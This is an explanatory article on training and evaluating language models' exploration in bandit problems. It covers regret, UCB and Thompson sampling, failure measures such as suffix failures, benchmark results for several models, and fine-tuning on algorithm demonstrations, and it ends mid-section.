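# Training language models to explore with algorithm demonstrations and reinforcement learning

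## The choice between exploring and exploiting, and how it is measured

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Anyone who chooses repeatedly and learns only from the options they try needs both. Exploring too little can leave a better option undiscovered, while exploring too much wastes choices on learning what is already known.

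Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to choose between exploring and exploiting whenever people use them as agents that act over many steps. Without special training, they often explore badly. Several research groups have therefore tried to train them to explore better, by having the model copy an algorithm that explores well or by rewarding it for good results. Much of this work starts from a small test problem called the multi-armed bandit.

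### The bandit problem and regret

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. The original application was medical trials (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). For example, a doctor has five treatments for an illness but does not know what share of patients each one works for. Patients arrive one at a time. The doctor picks a treatment, sees how that patient does, and can use the result when treating the next one. In the standard vocabulary, each treatment is an arm, each outcome is a reward, and each patient is a step.

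The doctor never learns how the same patient would have done on another treatment. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) attributes the difficulty to this missing feedback. If the learner saw every arm's reward at every step, choosing the arm with the best record would work fine.

The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm at every step. Write μ(a) for the true average reward of arm a, M for the average of the best arm, and aₜ for the arm chosen at step t. Regret after T steps is then

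R(T) = T × M − Σ μ(aₜ), with the sum running from t = 1 to t = T.

Suppose the best treatment works for 60% of patients and the doctor gives ten patients one that works for 40%. Those ten choices add 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 to the regret, regardless of how the ten patients fare. Computing regret requires the true averages, so in practice only someone who built the test problem can do it. As Slivkins points out, some problems allow more reward than others, so measuring the shortfall from the best arm, rather than the total reward, makes them comparable.

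No method can count on zero regret, since finding the best arm means sometimes pulling the others. A method succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. With linear regret, the chooser loses about as much per step after a million steps as after a hundred. It may have settled permanently on a worse arm, or it may know the best arm and still spend a fixed share of its steps on the others. Foster and Rakhlin show that with A arms and T steps, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of √(A × T) on some problem. At that rate, taking four times as many steps doubles the total regret and halves the average loss per step. On any fixed problem, the regret of good algorithms grows only logarithmically with T, much more slowly than in this worst case.

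### Four algorithms

The greedy policy tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the best average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin give a two-arm example where this fails. A steady arm always gives a reward of ½, while a risky arm gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so the risky arm is better by ¼ per step on average. With probability ¼, the first pull of the risky arm gives 0. The greedy policy then never tries that arm again, because its average of 0 stays below the steady arm's ½. Regret then grows linearly, by ¼ per step.

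Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy policy. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 0.1. This ensures that no arm is neglected permanently, but an arm that has failed fifty times gets as many random pulls as one that has barely been tried. With a constant ε, these pulls continue forever, so regret is still linear. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a schedule in which ε falls in proportion to 1/t and regret grows only logarithmically. The schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second-best, and performance drops quickly if that bound is loose.

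UCB, short for Upper Confidence Bound, explores where the evidence is thin. At each step it picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, t is the number of steps so far, and C is a constant that sets how much exploring the algorithm does. The second term is a bonus for being little tried. It shrinks as N grows. Because of log t, it also creeps upward for an arm that nobody is pulling, so UCB never drops an arm for good (a property missing from the variant that one of Chen and colleagues' trained models adopted).

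UCB keeps regret low by using optimistic estimates. With a large enough bonus, an arm's true average very rarely exceeds its observed average plus the bonus. If UCB picks a good arm, little reward is lost. If it picks a poor one, the bonus must have been large, and each pull shrinks that bonus, so UCB cannot make large mistakes many times. Foster and Rakhlin use this argument to prove that UCB's regret stays within a logarithmic factor of the √(A × T) floor.

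Thompson sampling is the oldest of these exploration methods. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, in the first paper on the bandit problem. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, starting from an initial guess and updating after every reward. At each step it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence. An arm with a poor but short record has a wide distribution, so it still sometimes gets the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and exploration fades without a preset schedule. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) first proved that the method's regret grows only logarithmically.

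An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the rules differ. Five arms have been pulled 20 times in total, so t = 20 and log t (the natural logarithm) is about 3.00.

| Arm | Pulls (N) | Average reward | √(log t / N) | UCB sum, C = 0.5 | UCB sum, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 1.731 | 0.616 | **3.213** |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 1.224 | 0.893 | 2.729 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 0.654 | 1.117 | 2.098 |
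| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.999 | 0.779 | 2.278 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | 0.654 | **1.342** | 2.323 |

With C = 0.5, the value that Chen and colleagues use, arm 4 scores highest: 1.015 + 0.5 × 0.654 = 1.342. With C = 2, arm 0 scores highest, although its only pull gave a negative reward: −0.249 + 2 × 1.731 = 3.213. The choice switches at a C of about 1.17. The greedy policy picks arm 4. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 picks arm 4 with probability 92% and each of the others with probability 2%. Thompson sampling depends on the initial guess. If that guess is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rewards also have variance 1, arm 2's draw is higher than arm 4's about 35% of the time, and arm 0's is higher than arm 4's about 10% of the time.

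### How a language model plays a bandit

A language model reads and writes text, so a program has to describe the game in words and convert the model's replies into moves. At each step the program sends a prompt with a description of the problem and the record of play so far. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that described a room with five buttons, coloured blue, green, red, yellow and purple, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. In another version the model chose which advertisement to show. In the button version, the model replies with a colour, and the program draws a reward, adds it to the record and sends the next prompt. A run of 100 steps takes 100 separate queries, and only what is in the prompt carries over from one to the next.

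The record can take two forms. A raw history lists every step (blue, reward 1; green, reward 0; and so on). A summarised history gives only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. The raw list gets longer with every step, as Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) note in *EVOLVE*, while the summary stays short and still contains what a good policy needs. UCB uses only those counts and averages and the total step count, so providing a summary does much of the algorithm's bookkeeping for the model.

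Many prompts also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before it states its action. The model can use it to work through calculations like the ones in the table. The program then discards the reasoning and extracts the action, usually by searching for a fixed pattern. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, look for "ACTION=" followed by the name of an arm. If they find no valid arm, they play a random one, so badly formatted answers add a little exploration. Another source of randomness is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely reply, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues used that setting to isolate exploration that comes from the model itself.

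In a contextual bandit, the best arm depends on information that arrives at each step. The doctor now reads the patient's file before choosing and has to learn which treatment suits which patient. Nie and colleagues built a version from real film ratings. The model gets a user's age, occupation and home county, plus five numbers that encode the user's taste, and recommends one of 10 or 30 films. Regret now compares each choice with the best film for that user. UCB can be adapted if the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm then estimates the weights and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain. Summaries are less useful here because each combination of user and film may come up only once or twice, and an average over so few cases is unreliable.

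### Stages of training, and two meanings of exploration

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. A model with only this training is a base model. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, typically on examples of good replies and people's judgements of which replies are better. Most people use the resulting instruction-tuned models, and Chen and colleagues started with this kind of model.

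Researchers can then train the model for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, they provide the reply they want for each prompt, and the model learns to predict it. Demonstration fine-tuning does this for bandits, using the arm UCB would pick as the reply, with or without the arithmetic. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own replies and the game returns a reward. The update then makes replies more likely if they earned more than expected and less likely if they earned less.

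The word "exploration" has two meanings here. During in-context exploration, the model's weights stay fixed. The model tries an arm, and the result is added to the prompt so that later choices can draw on it. Training-time exploration is variety in the model's outputs while reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning changes its weights. RL can only strengthen replies that the model produces, so if the model always answers in the same way, the update has no differing replies to compare. Schmied and colleagues tested epsilon-greedy and other methods of adding this variety.

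Exploration in context and exploration during training can occur separately. A model can learn to explore in context from UCB's choices, with no trial and error of its own during training. A model can also try many different replies during training and still end up with a policy that settles on the first arm that gives a reward. When the training task is itself a bandit, pulling a new arm is exploration in both senses, because the result informs the rest of that run and also contributes to the weight update.

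### Measuring exploration

Regret measures how much reward a policy lost, but not why. Single decisions don't help much either, because different policies can make the same choice, as the greedy policy and UCB with C = 0.5 do in the table above. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave policies a ready-made history of 30 steps and looked at the next choice. UCB picked the least-tried arm between 9% and 46% of the time, depending on which algorithm had produced the history. So researchers mostly look for patterns over whole runs.

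The simplest measure is action coverage, which Schmied and colleagues define as the share of available actions tried at least once by a given step. Low coverage late in a run clearly indicates too little exploration. A policy with high coverage may still have explored too little, because one unlucky pull can make a policy stop choosing the best arm, as in the example of the steady and the risky arm.

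Krishnamurthy and colleagues added two measures for failures that coverage misses. A suffix failure is a run in which the policy never chooses the best arm after a given step, often the halfway point. Such a run is unlikely to recover with more time, since a policy that does not pull the best arm gathers no evidence that it is the best. In a uniform-like failure, the policy keeps choosing all arms about equally often and makes no use of what it has observed. This is measured by multiplying the share of steps that went to the least-chosen arm by the number of arms, so that 1 means a perfectly even spread. On their harder five-button problem, the value after 100 steps was 0.05 for the greedy policy, 0.18 for UCB and 0.28 for Thompson sampling. Both measures are necessary because a policy that picks arms at random would almost never show a suffix failure, and the greedy policy never looks uniform.

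Over short runs, average reward can miss a failure to explore, even though it seems a more natural test than either of the other two. In that five-button problem, the best button pays out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran each of the standard algorithms 1,000 times for 200 steps. On a scale from 0 (always pressing a worse button) to 1 (always pressing the best), the median reward was 0.60 for the greedy policy and 0.59 for Thompson sampling. Yet in 47% of its runs, the greedy policy never pressed the best button in the second half, while for Thompson sampling that rate rounded to zero. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern with a different kind of reward. After 50 steps, the greedy policy and UCB had both averaged 0.91 per step, but the greedy policy had suffix failures in 25% of runs and UCB in 3.1%.

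In short runs, a greedy policy can earn as much average reward as one that explores. This is partly because exploring lowers reward early and raises it later, and a short run can end before the gains make up for the losses. Averaging also hides the greedy policy's failures, since the runs in which it happens to settle on the best arm almost immediately make up for the runs in which it gets stuck on a worse one. Longer runs would separate the two policies, but every step requires a paid query to a model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues issued about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5 alone, and could still afford only 20 runs of 100 steps for each version of the prompt.

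Suffix failures are also an incomplete measure, because they count how often a policy stops choosing the best arm but not how much reward it loses as a result. In Chen and colleagues' test, the arms' true average rewards were random, so the second-best arm was sometimes nearly as good as the best. The greedy policy stopped choosing the best arm in a quarter of its runs, but after 300 steps its average reward was only about 3% below UCB's.

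## How language models explore without special training

Most research on how language models explore starts from the experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 without extra training on bandits. Nearly every combination of model and prompt failed on the harder five-button problem. By late 2026, the strongest models could plan a short series of experiments almost as well as a purpose-built program. But they lost track of earlier findings on long tasks, and in simulated kitchens they left visible cupboards unopened.

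### GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt

Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted to know whether any wording of the prompt would make a model explore. Their basic prompt described the buttons, gave no advice, listed the raw history and asked for a colour without any reasoning. They then tried five changes:

- advertisements instead of buttons, which might remind the model of bandit algorithms, since companies use these to choose what to show
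- a hint to balance exploration and exploitation
- a summarised history
- a chain of thought
- an answer in the form of probabilities, from which the program drew an arm

Using or omitting each of the five changes gives 32 prompts. GPT-4 was too expensive to test on all of them, so it was tested on a selection, with ten runs of 100 steps per prompt. The table shows seven of these prompts, with the standard algorithms (1,000 runs each) for comparison. "Evenness" is the measure of uniform-like failure, and a value of 1 means the policy chose all arms equally often.

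| Policy | Suffix failures | Evenness | Steps spent on the arm with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic + chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic + probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same + a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |
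| Greedy policy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |

Ten runs per prompt are too few to reliably distinguish 50% from 70%. A longer test of the basic prompt, with 20 runs of 500 steps each, confirmed the failure. In over 60% of these runs, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. In most of the others, it found the best button early and stayed with it.

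GPT-4 could get stuck in more than one way. With a summary and no reasoning, it picked the button with the best average 99% of the time, almost exactly as the greedy policy would. With the raw history, it did so only 52% of the time, less often than UCB, but got stuck about as often as it did with the summary. It tended to press one button many times in a row, even when another had a better record. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities prevented suffix failures, but it then kept spreading its choices over all the buttons and earned less than the standard algorithms in longer runs.

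The only combination that avoided both problems was GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and a chain of thought, at temperature 0. Each prompt also had to end with a reminder to reason before answering, since GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the request appeared only in the opening instructions. In 40 further runs of 200 steps with this setup, 3% had suffix failures. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw history, the rate rose to 12%. They concluded that GPT-4 could explore if the history was summarized for it, and that harder problems, where a useful summary is difficult to write, might require training.

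That is about five failed runs against one, which is weak evidence that the summary made the difference. The comparison with UCB provides stronger evidence, because UCB failed in 2% of 1,000 runs, and a policy that explored equally well would be very unlikely to fail in five of 40.

The failures also depended on how noisy the problem was. On an easier version with four buttons, where the best gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, most GPT-4 prompts had no suffix failures. GPT-4 was nearly greedy there, which works well when a few presses are enough to reveal the best button. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 throughout, and Llama 2 was usually worse still.

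### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

Schmied and colleagues studied such failures in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). They found three causes: greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap.

Greediness means favouring the best of the few arms tried so far. On 64 bandits with ten arms, the 2B model had tried 40% of the arms after 50 steps, and the 9B and 27B models had tried 65%. Coverage hardly grew after the tenth step. Without a chain of thought, all three models tried only about a quarter of the arms. With twenty arms, even the largest models covered only 45%, although 50 steps is too short a run to judge how much this affects regret. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB at that point, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short run.

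Frequency bias means repeating whichever action appears most often in the prompt, regardless of its reward. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random play and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the 27B model 14%. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they called the bias an artefact of supervised pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing patterns in text. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they added that the smaller models' limited capability might also cause it.

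A model has a knowing-doing gap when it works out the right action in its reasoning but takes a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the same arm as the real algorithm. By this measure, 87% of the reasoning was correct, but the model mostly took the greedy action. It took the action it had identified as best in only about 21% of decisions.

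The paper gives the greedy share as both 58% of all decisions and 64% of decisions with correct reasoning. In the ICLR version's detailed results, 58.1% of all decisions combined correct reasoning with a greedy action, 21.6% combined it with the UCB action, and 10.6% combined it with some other action. Correct reasoning therefore totals 90.3%, slightly more than the stated 87%, and 58.1 divided by 90.3 gives 64%.

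The experiment defined a greedy action as the one with the highest UCB value among the arms the model had already tried. The greedy action could therefore differ from the UCB action only when an untried arm had the highest value overall. So in well over half of its decisions, the model correctly worked out that it should try a new arm but chose one it had already tried.

The models also performed much better when the program played every arm once before handing over to them. Schmied and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 27B model then almost matched UCB, though their 2026 version mentions only large improvements. Gemma 2 could apparently use information about the arms but did not gather it. The researchers found similar biases in other open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and reduced Gemma 2's biases with RL fine-tuning. They did not test the largest commercial models.

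### Searching for a hidden optimum

Newer models also tended to settle early in a different kind of task. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden landscape. Only the best solution found counted, so a poor query did no harm beyond using up one turn.

Each task contains a trap that looks good early on. In HillSearch, the model queries points on a line and receives the height of a hidden curve at each. The curve has one narrow peak of height 20 and seven others no higher than 5. In TreeSearch, some branches give high rewards at first and then stall, while others start low and keep improving. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false switches and gets back the number of hidden conditions it has met, out of 120. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, so changing one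 switch at a time gives little indication of how to meet it.

Programs a few lines long outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on three search tasks. With 48 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.72 on HillSearch, 0.63 on TreeSearch and 0.78 on MaxSatSearch, while the programs scored 0.97, 0.96 and 0.84. A score of 1 means finding the best possible solution. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole line and uses the rest near the highest point found. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, repeatedly queried around a low peak and followed a bad branch all the way to its end.

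The simple programs had an advantage because the people who designed the traps also chose the programs' settings. A fairer comparison is between a model and itself. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries into four runs of 12 and kept the best result. The split cannot help an ideal searcher, which could make the same queries in one run, but it raised GPT-5's score on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94. Starting afresh forced the model to try other branches, which it had not done in a single long run. The split made little difference to GPT-5 on the other two tasks.

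GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so these results may understate its ability. But more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. At a medium setting, GPT-5 mini scored lower on HillSearch (0.58 instead of 0.77) and TreeSearch (0.54 instead of 0.64), and about the same on MaxSatSearch.

### The names of the options

A language model sees the names of the arms in a bandit problem, which a bandit algorithm ignores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much these names matter. Their main results used three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best one. The names were either random strings such as "f4tjo5" or words that suggested a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, they swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

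Regret is scaled from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random strings as arm names, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, about the same as UCB's 0.15. With helpful ranking words as names, its regret fell to 0.00, and with misleading ones it rose to 0.79. In the misleading case, the model tended to pick the arm called "Highest", receive 25 and keep choosing it, so it never found another arm that gave 75. OLMo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model, also reached 0.79 with the misleading names. In a version about choosing farmland, its regret was 0.01 when "Productive Grassland" was the best field and 0.97 when it was the worst.

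The models also responded to the sign of the rewards, exploring much more when the researchers shifted them to −25, −50 and −75 without changing the differences between the arms. They seem to treat a positive reward as good and a negative one as bad, regardless of what the other arms give. Warning the model that names might be misleading usually reduced regret when they were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

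Most of the misleading names had little effect on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose regret was close to UCB's in nearly every condition. The exception was a task about recommending clothes to a described user, where its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other tasks may have been too easy for this model to need its prior associations. They used ten runs per condition, enough to establish the largest gaps but not the small ones. Their only evidence on large frontier reasoning models is a sample of reasoning in which the names still influence the choice.

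### What persists in the strongest models

The evidence for several of these failures comes only from small or older models. Frequency bias was severe in the 2B version of Gemma 2 and mostly absent from the 27B version. The knowing-doing gap, in the form described above, has been measured only in Gemma 2 27B. The suffix failures on the five-button problem occurred in models from 2023. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested much stronger models, though on different kinds of task. These models still fail to gather available evidence and still commit too early, but not on every task.

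Lorup (2026) reports more favourable results in *Openhagen Worlds*, a set of 27 types of puzzle in which a model runs experiments and then commits to an answer. In one of the easiest, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the model has five tests to find it. Each test can pool any number of samples, so the solution is to halve the candidates each time. For comparison, Lorup wrote an "oracle" for each puzzle, a program that tracks every explanation still consistent with the evidence and picks the experiment that best separates them. He included a difficulty level only if the oracle solved at least 75% of test cases and the best policy without such reasoning solved at most 25%.

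In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 45 standard puzzles. The table shows how many of 84 harder puzzles each system solved. A campaign is a chain of questions about one hidden system, and one wrong answer fails the whole chain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a fast model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen3.8-27B is a smaller open-weight model.

| Harder puzzles | Oracle | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek Flash, maximum effort | DeepSeek Flash, default effort | Qwen3.8-27B |
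|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions (42) | 38 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Campaigns of three or five stages (28) | 28 | 26 | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Campaigns of eight or more stages (14) | 13 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| All (84) | 79 | 71 | 57 | 32 | 7 |

Much of the variation in results comes from how much a model reasons. Flash went from solving 32 puzzles to 57 when it could reason for longer, so a poor result at a low reasoning setting is weak evidence about what a model can do.

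These scores also measure more than exploration. At their default settings, Flash and the Qwen model ran similar numbers of experiments on most levels, yet Flash succeeded 3.9 times as often on the puzzles both played. Lorup concludes that the difference came mostly from what each model inferred from similar evidence. The puzzles are also easier than a bandit in one respect. Experiments don't reduce the reward, and the prompt states how many remain, so the model never has to give up a good option to learn about another.

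Choosing the right experiment matters especially in rule induction, where the model must find a hidden rule about triples of numbers by testing whether particular triples satisfy it. On the standard levels, running experiments in a fixed order solved at most 28% of cases, even with the oracle interpreting the results. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the pilot, solved 8, 7 and 4 of 16 cases on three increasingly hard levels, while the oracle solved 14 on each. Some of that gap may come from faulty reasoning about the results rather than poor choice of experiments.

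Long campaigns caused a different problem, in which the model was willing to explore but failed at memory and planning. Lorup built some campaigns with up to 20 stages, in which old results disappeared from the prompt and the model could keep notes in a small notebook. On the longest version of a counterfeit-coin puzzle, GPT-6.1 Sol solved one case out of eight, while the oracle solved all eight. An audit of 32 failed long campaigns found that the model had used up its experiments in all of them and had left space in the notebook in 29. It spent experiments rediscovering facts it had not written down.

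Frontier models did much worse when they had to search a physical space. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had models control a robot in simulated kitchens. Each of the ten tasks required information that the robot had to find, for example by looking for objects in closed cupboards, reading labels under mugs or weighing parcels to find the odd one out. The model had the robot press a button when it judged the task finished. Over 500 episodes per model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2.0%.

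Poor physical skill explains only part of this. When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested the physical skills separately, the best three models succeeded in 72% to 81% of attempts. The researchers then traced each failure of these three models to its first uncorrected error. The most common error was failing to gather evidence, at 43% to 46%, while poor execution accounted for 18% to 21%. In more than a quarter of all failures, the robot had never opened a drawer, box or cover that held a needed object, though it had usually appeared in the robot's camera images at least five times.

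Models also committed before they had the evidence. In the parcel task, they put 71% to 84% of the wrongly chosen parcels in the box before any weighing could have shown whether those parcels were odd. Across all tasks, premature commitments made up about a tenth of failures.

Some cupboards went unsearched because the models ran out of moves. Each episode allowed 200, and 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures came in episodes where it used them all, compared with 8% of GPT-6 Astra's and 1% of Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 often gave up instead, typically with about 24 moves left. The models also ran mostly at medium reasoning effort, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol ran at higher effort in Lorup's pilot, so the difference between its two results cannot be attributed to the physical setting alone.

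The strongest models also differ in how well they learn by trial and error. In one kitchen task, the robot has to slide bolts in the right order to open a box. With the bolts visible, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both succeeded 94% of the time. When a cover hid which bolt was blocking which, they had to find the order by trying. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded 96% of the time, but Opus 5.5 fell to 37%. In about half of its failures, Opus 5.5 had pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

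## Fine-tuning on demonstrations from bandit algorithms

Bandits are well suited to demonstration fine-tuning because algorithms such as UCB already play them well and take little compute to run many thousands of times. The language model learns to predict the algorithm's choices, then plays new bandits by itself with fixed weights. Models trained this way have usually explored much better than models without this training, and on short problems some have matched UCB's regret.

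### From UCB's choices to training text

A program creates a set of bandits and has UCB play each one, recording every arm and reward. For each step, it writes a prompt containing the earlier arms and rewards, with the same kind of instructions that the model will get when it plays. The correct reply is the arm that UCB chose at that step, so a run of 300 steps gives 300 training examples.

Suppose UCB has pressed each of five buttons once, and green gave a reward of 1 while the others gave 0. It then pressed green twice more and received 0 both times. Green still has the best average, 0.33 against 0 for the others, so the greedy policy would press it again. With C = 1, however, UCB's sum of average and exploration bonus is 0.33 + 0.81 = 1.14 for green and 0 + 1.40 = 1.40 for each of the others, so the correct reply is one of the other buttons, such as blue.

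Training then adjusts the model's weights to make UCB's choices as likely as possible. The loss that Nie and colleagues minimise is

L = −average of log π(aₜ | φ(Hₜ)),

where Hₜ is the history before step t, φ(Hₜ) is that history written as text, aₜ is the arm UCB chose, and π(aₜ | φ(Hₜ)) is the probability that the model gives to that arm. The average runs over all training examples. An example adds little to the loss if the model gives UCB's arm a probability of 0.9 (−log 0.9 = 0.11) and much more if the probability is 0.1 (−log 0.1 = 2.30). This is maximum likelihood, the same principle as in pretraining, but here it applies only to the words that name the arm. Rewards appear in the prompt but not in the loss, so the model gets no credit for a choice that earns more than UCB's.

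### Algorithm distillation

The method builds on algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Earlier researchers had trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on records of expert play. These models could copy a good policy but could not improve through trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected that this was because the records did not show an agent learning.

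They therefore ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its entire training history. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the preceding observations, actions and rewards, with a context long enough to span several episodes. Because the policy improves over each history, the transformer can predict later actions well only if it has learned how experience changes the policy. On new tasks, it improved from its own history while its weights stayed fixed.

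One test used a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls and UCB as the source algorithm. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time during testing. The transformer performed better after this reversal than RL², a network trained directly on rewards. A transformer trained only on expert play did poorly in both conditions.

Laskin and colleagues trained models from random weights on numerical records from one family of tasks at a time. The language-model version starts with pretrained weights and uses tasks described in words, so the same model can attempt a bandit with new names and a new story. Its data also take less compute to generate because UCB needs no training, whereas algorithm distillation can require training thousands of RL algorithms to collect enough learning histories, as *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context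 RL* (2024) points out.

Nie and colleagues distinguish their method from behaviour cloning, in which a model copies a fixed policy, because they see demonstration fine-tuning as copying a process of improvement. But when the teacher is UCB, its rule is also fixed, and its choices change only because the counts and averages do. The distinction therefore depends on whether the prompt contains the history.

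### BanditBench

To test the method on language models, Nie and colleagues built BanditBench, a collection of 16 bandit problems and two contextual ones, all described in words. The 16 problems combine four features, each with two versions:

- The model chooses among 5 or 20 arms.
- Rewards are either 0 or 1, or they follow a normal distribution.
- The best arm is easy or hard to identify. In the easy version with rewards of 0 or 1, it pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the hard version, the figures are 60% and 40%. With normal rewards, the standard deviation is 1 or 3.
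- The arms have arbitrary names, such as "Video AA", or descriptive ones, such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals".

The contextual problems are the film recommendations described earlier, with 10 or 30 films.

Nie and colleagues tested four Google models, from smallest to largest: Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They fine-tuned only Flash. Each system, meaning a model with a particular prompt format and training, played each problem 30 times.

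Total rewards on such different problems are hard to combine, so the main score is a pairwise win-rate. For each problem, a statistical test compares the rewards of two systems over their 30 runs. A system wins if its reward is significantly higher (p < 0.05). The win-rate is the share of all comparisons, including inconclusive ones, that a system wins.

This makes the score depend on which other systems are in the ranking. Of the 33 systems in the bandit ranking, 14 were versions of the two small Gemma models, which nearly every version of Flash and Pro outscored. A win-rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a system earned 65% of UCB's reward or beat UCB 65% of the time. The contextual ranking is also coarse, because its 15 systems are compared on only two problems, which gives 28 comparisons per system.

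UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons on the bandits, and its contextual version won 96.4%. The table shows the percentage win rates of Flash and Pro, with the higher score given where Nie and colleagues tried two sets of demonstrations.

| System | Bandits: raw history | Bandits: summary | Bandits: UCB values | Contextual: raw history | Contextual: UCB values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, untrained | 27.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
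| Flash, demonstrations in the prompt | 27.5 | 50.2 | – | 3.6 | 60.7 |
| Flash, fine-tuned | 65.6 | – | 28.3 | 28.6 | 89.3 |
| Pro, untrained | 45.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 7.1 | 64.3 |
| Pro, demonstrations in the prompt | 39.1 | 56.4 | – | 7.1 | 25.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which prompt formats some results used. In its results table, the 50.2% and 56.4% are for prompts with UCB values, and in its text, the 28.3% is for summaries. The table above follows the paper's appendix, which lists every bandit system with its settings.

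### Supplying UCB's values in the prompt

The columns headed "UCB values" cover runs in which a program calculates the two terms of the UCB sum, the average reward and the bonus, for every arm at each step and writes them into the prompt. The model only has to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the highest total. In a contextual bandit, the program also estimates how much each user will like each film.

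The values helped most in the contextual problems, where they raised Flash's wins from none to 13 and Pro's from two to 18 out of 28 comparisons. On ordinary bandits, they helped Pro no more than a plain summary of counts and averages did. Compared with a raw history, they raised Flash's score from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20 arms but lowered it from 33.6% to 26.6% with five. The Gemma models did worse overall.

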